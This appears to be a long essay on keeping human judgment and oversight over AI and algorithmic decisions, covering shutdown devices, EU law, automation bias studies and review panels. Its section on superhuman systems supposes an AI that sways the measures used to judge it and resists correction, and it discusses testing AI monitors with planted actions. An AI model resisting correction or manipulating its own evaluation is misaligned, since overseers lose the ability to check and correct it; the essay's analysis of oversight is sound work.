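People can delegate the shutdown of an AI system by writing the rule in advance and having a separate, simpler device apply it, as nuclear plants do with the systems that shut down a reactor. The AI system then doesn't control this check on it. People should still decide whether to restart it, because there is usually time for that decision. They also need to plan for cases where the shutdown itself is dangerous. If an AI system runs a city's power grid, for example, the device should pass control to a simpler program instead of just turning the AI system off.

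Broader emergency powers need stricter limits. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) notes that a Roman dictator could serve for at most six months and had to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus ended his emergency in sixteen days and resigned soon after. But Rost adds that emergency powers tend to expand and persist once there is less pressure to give them up. If an AI system may cut off parts of the internet during an attack, that power should expire on a fixed date unless people renew it.

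### Keeping decisions costs lives

Suppose the police fail to protect 60 women a year who are later badly hurt, and a machine would fail to protect only 40. If police officers still decide whom to protect, 20 more women are badly hurt each year, and it would be hard to justify this to them by saying that someone is answerable.

For most decisions, this objection is right. Engin and colleagues accept that a government also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives. A presumption should give way when people agree about the ends, a fair trial has shown that the machine does better, and they can stop using it if that changes. These conditions are easiest to meet for tasks like driving or reading X-rays, where AI could save many lives and the five questions seldom count against using it.

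The objection is much weaker against the rule that people must keep control of the checks. We know the figures of 40 and 60 only because somebody other than the machine counts the women who were hurt. Rost points out that anyone who defends a ruler by its results needs an independent way to evaluate them. If the machine also decided which injuries to count, its figure of 40 would not be evidence that it had done better. So even if better results can outweigh a presumption, they can't justify giving up our way of finding out whether they are better.

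### People are biased, and busy

Judges treat similar defendants differently, and an asylum seeker's chances can depend on which judge hears the case. Engin and colleagues grant that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and contest. Caputo adds that an algorithm's faults may be easier to correct than a person's. These are good reasons to delegate decisions where consistency matters most, such as calculating a fine.

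A judge who keeps the decision on bail can still use a machine to check whether she sets it higher for Black defendants than for white ones with similar records. If she does, she would then have to explain the difference or change her practice. But bias is a poor reason to let a machine choose goals. If many of a town's voters are prejudiced, somebody still has to choose the machine's values, either those same voters or a few engineers whom nobody elected.

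Another objection is that few real decisions resemble the town meeting about the hospital. Herzog acknowledges in *Old Facts, New Beginnings* that one might dismiss Arendt's politics as an ideal people hardly ever achieve, and that unequal power often prevents them from judging together. A commissioner with five minutes for each defendant has little chance to imagine how the case looks from other people's positions. It would be wrong to use Arendt's ideas to defend such a hearing, though there may be other reasons to keep it, such as that it lets lawyers argue with the commissioner.

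But people do sometimes meet as equals, as Herzog's patients do when they campaign to change a health system, and Arendt's account gives us a reason to protect those occasions. It gives us a much stronger reason to keep the vote on the hospital with the council than to keep every routine decision with an official.

### Lists get old

Any fixed list of judgments reserved for people will become outdated. Weizenbaum objected to computers as psychotherapists in 1976, but many people now discuss their troubles with chatbots. The five questions should last longer than a list because their answers can change. For example, if researchers found a reliable way to tell why a model made a decision, people could check some decisions they can't check now.

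Judgments can also return to people. *Accountable partial understanding* recommends narrowing an AI system's permissions when the evidence about it weakens. In one of its examples, AI might search an insulin delivery system for security flaws by itself, while people decide on any change that affects treatment.

But if people can revise the list, they can also remove every item from it. Engin and colleagues expect the pressure to delegate to grow as AI improves, because people find it harder to second-guess a system that performs well. Rost describes how legislatures might hand over one area after another, each time by a proper vote and for sensible reasons, until they have little left to decide. People should therefore make it harder to give up their checks on AI than to change the rest of the list. They could require two votes with an election in between, as some countries do for constitutional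 amendments.

### When people can no longer follow

All of this assumes that people can understand what they are deciding. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A large enough gap in ability, on Rost's account, would undermine the usual grounds for authority.

Legislators know less about interest rates than a central banker does, but they can see whether she meets her inflation target, question her in a hearing, and replace her. If she explains herself badly, they can still judge her by inflation. With an AI system far more capable than people, each of these checks would require people to evaluate what the system was doing. They would be unable to do that, so the checks would all fail together.

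Better tools may help people see a system's reasoning, but Rost worries more that people might see all of it and still be unable to follow it. They could try to judge the system by its results instead. But a vastly more capable system might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it might influence the measures people used to judge it. To take back its authority, people would also need the system to accept correction or be unable to resist, and nobody has shown how to guarantee either.

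One could object that a superintelligent ruler was bound to fail Rost's criteria because they come from democratic theory. Rost answers that existing institutions vary in how well they meet the same criteria, and that central banks largely meet the one for accountability. This is a fair answer, although someone who values government only for its results could still reject some of the criteria.

The gap may also matter less for some decisions than for others. Mathematicians can use a fairly simple program to check a proof that none of them could have found, but no program can check whether a risk is worth taking. If a chief executive can't understand the evidence about a model, her approval will be a formality even if a rule reserves the decision for her.

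So the objection succeeds against the view that reserving a decision is enough. But it doesn't show that the machine has a right to rule, because Estlund's objection to rule by experts holds however wide the gap is. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports Elon Musk's view that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors". On Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which Rost uses, people in that position would be dominated even if the machine never harmed them, because they could not dismiss it.

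A remaining option is to keep the gap from growing too wide, as Altman and Brockman propose in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible limit, since people would lose their independent check beyond it. But the proposal doesn't specify where the limit falls, who would verify that companies stop there, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

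Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any such plan will work. He argues that every alternative to letting AI take charge is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. Whether he is right depends partly on whether companies and governments can enforce a limit on each other, which nobody has yet tried. People should also keep the judgment of how wide to let the gap become, because that determines whether they can check any later system, and they will have to make it while they can still follow the evidence.

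## How can a reserved judgment be kept from becoming a mere signature?

People can lose a reserved judgment long before a machine outgrows their understanding, as the benefits officer did when she stopped reading her files. Several legal systems already reserve decisions for people. Their rules usually specify whether a person must take part, but are much vaguer about what that person must do.

### When a score counts as the decision

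Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

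Because the rule says "solely", an obvious way to avoid it is to have someone sign. The EU's Court of Justice restricted one version of this tactic in December 2023. A lender had turned down a German woman after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency answered in general terms and said that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she would have been left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency could say that it had decided nothing.

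By this reasoning, the benefits officer's signature would probably not have protected her agency after a year of clicking. But the court did not define "strongly". In the SCHUFA case, the German judges had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A high agreement rate proves little by itself, so a court would also have to find out what the officer looked at.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 so that companies could more easily automate decisions that a person could have made. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that human intervention might then become a formality. The EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early draft from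 the member states that seemed to drop the change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but cannot start negotiating until the European Parliament has one too. The original wording still applies for now.

### Rules about the reviewer

The EU's AI Act focuses more on the person who signs. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest demand, since someone can know about a bias and still have it. For systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must check a match before anyone acts on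 it, though the European Commission's *Article 14* includes exceptions for some police and border work.

These rules do not apply yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the EU postponed them in June 2026, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Regulators will then have to check compliance. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but ordinary compliance tests cannot easily show that the person beside it is overseeing the system effectively, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains.

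The Act's preamble adds that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A preamble helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. This one also leaves open whether a decision is human-driven if a judge signs a chatbot's draft after two minutes.

American rules about contractors offer a better answer to that question. A federal law of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform it. Guidance from 2011 gives examples such as commanding troops and conducting foreign relations. It allows contractors to draft options for officials, unless a draft is so close to a finished product that it effectively pre-empts the officials' decision. The same test would suit a ruling that a chatbot drafts for a judge. But the guidance concerns work that an agency gives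 to outsiders, so an agency that runs software on its own computers could argue that the guidance doesn't apply.

### A letter that nobody decided to send

Requiring a human decision can also hurt the people it should protect. In 2014 an Australian tax officer typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. The officer did not see the letter before it went out. It appeared to say that about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, and the tax office then asked for more interest.

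A majority of the Federal Court held in 2018 that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. In their view, a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and here there was only the letter. Justice Kerr dissented, partly because agencies increasingly act through machines and the law has to adapt.

The ruling let the agency disown its letter because no person had meant it. Citizens would have good reason to fear a general rule like this, since they can't see who read a letter before it was sent. Legislators can prevent the problem by making the agency answerable for whatever its computers send. Australia's social security law already treats a computer's decision as the decision of the official in charge. That gives the citizen someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't make anyone read her file.

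### Nuclear weapons

The gravest reserved judgment, whether to use nuclear weapons, has the weakest rule protecting it. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision, but their statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. It also covers only the decision itself, so either country could let AI detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, leaving its president a few minutes to agree.

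In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Like the child protection workers in Colorado, he had information from outside the system. A promise of human control is worth much more if it guarantees the person such information.

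### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 laws, guidelines and related documents. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's review of a particular decision as the algorithm makes it. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen emphasise an official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful".

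Green argues that people can't do what these policies require. Agencies adopt algorithms expecting them to predict better than officials do, then ask the same officials to pick out the bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction oneself. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they make people comfortable with systems they should have rejected.

Green's main example is a 2016 Wisconsin case in which a man named Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a risk score. The state's Supreme Court worried that such scores might be inaccurate and biased, but allowed them as long as judges used their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, the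 court's worries about inaccuracy and bias return.

The policies also give leaders someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigators. The investigators had been careless, but the chief had chosen to give them the system.

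Green's claim about cover is convincing, and the experiments on human-washing support it, but his claim about ability is too sweeping. He acknowledges that workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores, and in the Colorado trial, published later, children did better when workers had a score and could use their own discretion.

That trial also counts against one of his remedies. Green says that if an algorithm ignores something important, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. But the Colorado score may have helped because it left the workers to assess the new report.

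### His alternative

Green wants institutions to justify an algorithm before anyone uses it. In the first of two stages, an institution must write a report showing that the use crosses no red line, such as a ban on facial recognition by police, that the algorithm is accurate and open to inspection, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on discretion. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the deciding. In between, people should decide alone unless good research shows that the algorithm helps them.

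If an official is to review the algorithm's output, the agency must also show that such review works. Green suggests that the agency test the arrangement first on ordinary people, then on officials in a laboratory, and keep monitoring it once the system is in use. In the second stage of his proposal, the public or an elected body must approve the agency's report. His model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

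Under this plan, the benefits agency would have given some officers files with high scores but innocent explanations, such as two months' wages paid at once, and counted how many of the explanations the officers noticed. It would then have had to publish the result. The plan is much better than a rule that only requires an officer's signature, and it puts the burden on the people who buy the system.

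But the test might have misled the agency, because officers in a one-day exercise behave as the officer did in her first month, and the trouble appeared after a year. Monitoring could catch the trouble if the agency measured the officers' attention and not just how often they agreed with the score.

Under the plan, an agency that wants an algorithm must also show that it improves decisions, but officials who decide badly without one don't have to justify carrying on. Green rightly says that an agency can reform without buying software. Still, if bail judges detain far more people than they need to, a long approval process also harms people.

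Public approval can fail too. Most voters will never have their benefits stopped, so a council may approve a system with little scrutiny if it causes trouble for only a few poor residents. And if nobody reads the report before the vote, the council's approval is also a mere signature. The more easily AI can write such reports, the more a council will need people who question them.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

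A simpler remedy is to have the official commit to a judgment before she sees the machine's answer. Ujué Agudo, who recommends this, tested it with Liberal and other colleagues in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). They had 150 people from Spain judge three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

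Half the participants gave their verdict of high, medium or low before seeing the rating. The others saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their verdict. In the third case, where the rating was wrong, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first.

The people who had judged first then saw the rating too, and could confirm or change their judgment. Only 43% of them now gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that chance could easily produce. Of the 74 who had judged first, only 10 adopted the machine's rating and 32 gave the right answer, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium", perhaps as a compromise.

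The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants and nine cases with clearer evidence, three of which the AI got wrong. This time people gave their own verdicts as a probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, those who judged first averaged 18, and those who had already seen the AI's wrong rating averaged 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, those who judged first averaged 80, and the others 71. But after everyone had responded to the AI's ratings, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others got all three cases right.

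Judging before seeing the AI's rating therefore protected participants' first judgment but had almost no effect on their final one. The participants were not officials, and nobody's freedom depended on their answers. The final step may also have nudged them toward the AI's rating, since it asked them to approve that rating rather than their own verdict. Officials already work with similar screens. The experiments imitated RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners in Catalonia, and its users disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

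An agency should therefore record the officer's first view and, if the score disagrees, give both to somebody else instead of returning the case to her. Agudo and colleagues similarly suggest that people judge first, that AI give the second opinion, and that an auditor or committee settle disagreements.

### Reasons, and somebody to read them

The benefits agency asked for a written explanation only when the officer disagreed with a high score, so disagreeing took more work than agreeing. The obvious correction is to ask for reasons in both cases, or at least in a random sample of agreements.

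Some evidence suggests that having to justify a judgment helps. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of automation bias than the others. Those students expected to answer for their work in person, so the experiment supports requiring reasons that someone reads and asks about, but it is little evidence for requiring people to fill in a text box.

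Text boxes have also lost much of their value, because an officer can have a chatbot fill them in. A supervisor could instead pick a few cases a week and ask the officer which fact in the file would have changed her decision if it had been different. An officer who had read only the score would find this hard to answer.

### Planted errors

Airports test screeners' attention directly, using software that adds pictures of guns or bombs to the X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screeners whether they caught them. Screeners need this because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A person reviewing an accurate AI system is also looking for something rare,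 because the system seldom makes errors.

An agency could estimate how many real mistakes its officers miss by planting wrong scores in copies of closed files, where a missed error wouldn't cost anyone money. Suppose the officers catch 60% of the planted errors and correct 30 real ones. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, there were about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 real mistakes, and the officers missed about 20.

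Estimating how often officers catch errors requires many planted errors. If one officer catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, so it would be unfair to discipline her over that result. If a whole office catches 120 out of 200, the range narrows to 53% to 67%. The agency should also plant correct scores that look odd, or officers will learn to reject everything suspicious, including scores that are right.

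AI companies could do the same with the logs that their monitoring systems search. Staff might add a harmless imitation of a dangerous action and check whether the monitor flags it and whether a person acts on the alarm. But staff can only plant mistakes they have thought of, so reviewers who catch every planted error may still miss the kinds that neither group has imagined.

### Time, protection and screens

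An officer with a target of sixty files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and would have twenty-four if the target were twenty. If reading the payslips and phoning the claimant takes ten minutes, she cannot do it sixty times a day, however well trained she is. The other remedies can therefore work only if officials have enough time, though no trial has yet shown how much of that time they would spend checking the machine.

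The evidence on protecting people who override a machine's advice is also indirect. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Pilots have sent in more than a million reports. This suggests that people speak up more readily when they are less likely to be punished, but reporting a mistake is different from rejecting a machine's advice. A cautious agency could at least have supervisors check agreements as often as overrides, so that people don't draw scrutiny just by disagreeing with the machine.

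In the studies that Green reviews, explanations did not help people use an algorithm's predictions better, and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. Many designers had hoped that explanations would make a system's advice easier to check. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) had more success in *To Trust or to Think* with screens that made people think before relying on the AI, for example by asking for their own answer first. Participants using these screens to choose healthier ingredients for meals followed wrong advice less often than people who got ordinary explanations. They also disliked these screens the most, so an agency that asks its staff which design they prefer may choose the wrong one.

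Simpler changes also seem worth trying. The benefits officer's screen could show the payslips before the score, list what the score leaves out, and make accepting a score take as much work as rejecting it. It could also show how often high scores are right. RisCanvi does not show its users that only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

### Bringing other people in

All these remedies make one reviewer more careful. They can restore much of her ability to catch errors, which may be enough for a tax form. But a careful reviewer still sees the case from her own position, and what Arendt called plurality requires other people who see it differently and can tell her so.

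A second signature does not by itself create plurality. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared people who monitored an automated system alone with crews of two. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss a problem when the system gave no warning and to follow a wrong instruction. Each member of a pair can assume that the other is checking. The AI Act sensibly requires separate checks of a biometric match, but two people who separately glance at the same screen may still make the same mistake.

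Colleagues influence each other when they have to decide together. Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin (2010), in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, studied American appeal courts, where three judges usually hear a case. In sex discrimination cases, male judges were more likely to side with the person alleging discrimination if a woman sat with them. The study found no such consistent effect in the twelve other areas of law it examined. It shows that a colleague's presence can change a judge's vote where her experience is relevant, but not that the mixed panels were right more often, and no machine was advising the judges.

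Panels are expensive, so an agency might use them only when an officer's first judgment differs from the system's. If the earlier system gets 40 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and an officer who judges before seeing its answers is wrong 15% of the time, independently of the system's errors, she will disagree with 34 of its mistakes and 144 of its correct decisions. The panel will then review 178 cases. It won't see the 6 cases where she and the system make the same mistake, so nobody will notice those errors.

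| Who decides | Cases the panel reads | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The machine alone | 0 | 40 |
| The officer alone | 0 | 150 |
| A panel that is right 90% of the time, on disagreements | 178 | about 24 |
| A panel that is right 80% of the time, on disagreements | 178 | about 42 |

The panel improves on the machine only if it is right in more than about 81% of the disputed cases, which will tend to be the difficult ones. Shared mistakes also reduce the benefit. If the officer made half the machine's mistakes herself, with the same number of errors overall, even the better panel would leave about 35 wrong decisions. An agency should therefore test a panel before relying on it, as Green would insist. The members should write down their views separately before they talk, so that the first confident speaker doesn't decide the outcome.

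The person affected by a decision is often the one most likely to know something new. British tribunals that hear appeals about disability benefits have traditionally included a judge, a doctor and someone with experience of disability. In recent years they have found for the claimant in roughly two-thirds of hearings. When judges recorded their reasons in 2012, for earlier versions of these benefits, they most often cited what the claimant had told them in person. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so these results do not mean that officials got two-thirds of all decisions wrong. But many claimants evidently told the tribunal something that was not in the file.

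A hearing of this kind comes closer than any other remedy to judging together in Arendt's sense, because the panel members can question the claimant and each other, and have to give her an answer. It also helps legitimacy, since she can see who decided and why. She and the panel are still not equals, however, because they can stop her money and she has no similar power over them.

Citizens can more easily take part as equals when they decide on the rules. Green's second stage could include them if a council held a real debate about the benefits agency's system, with claimants in the room, and could reject the system or change the score at which the agency investigates. One such debate would cover thousands of files. At AI companies, a panel that included outsiders could likewise debate, before anyone reads the test results, how much risk a new model may carry. An agency with 10,000 claimants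 can't give each of them a hearing, but it can give one to the few whose payments it is about to stop.
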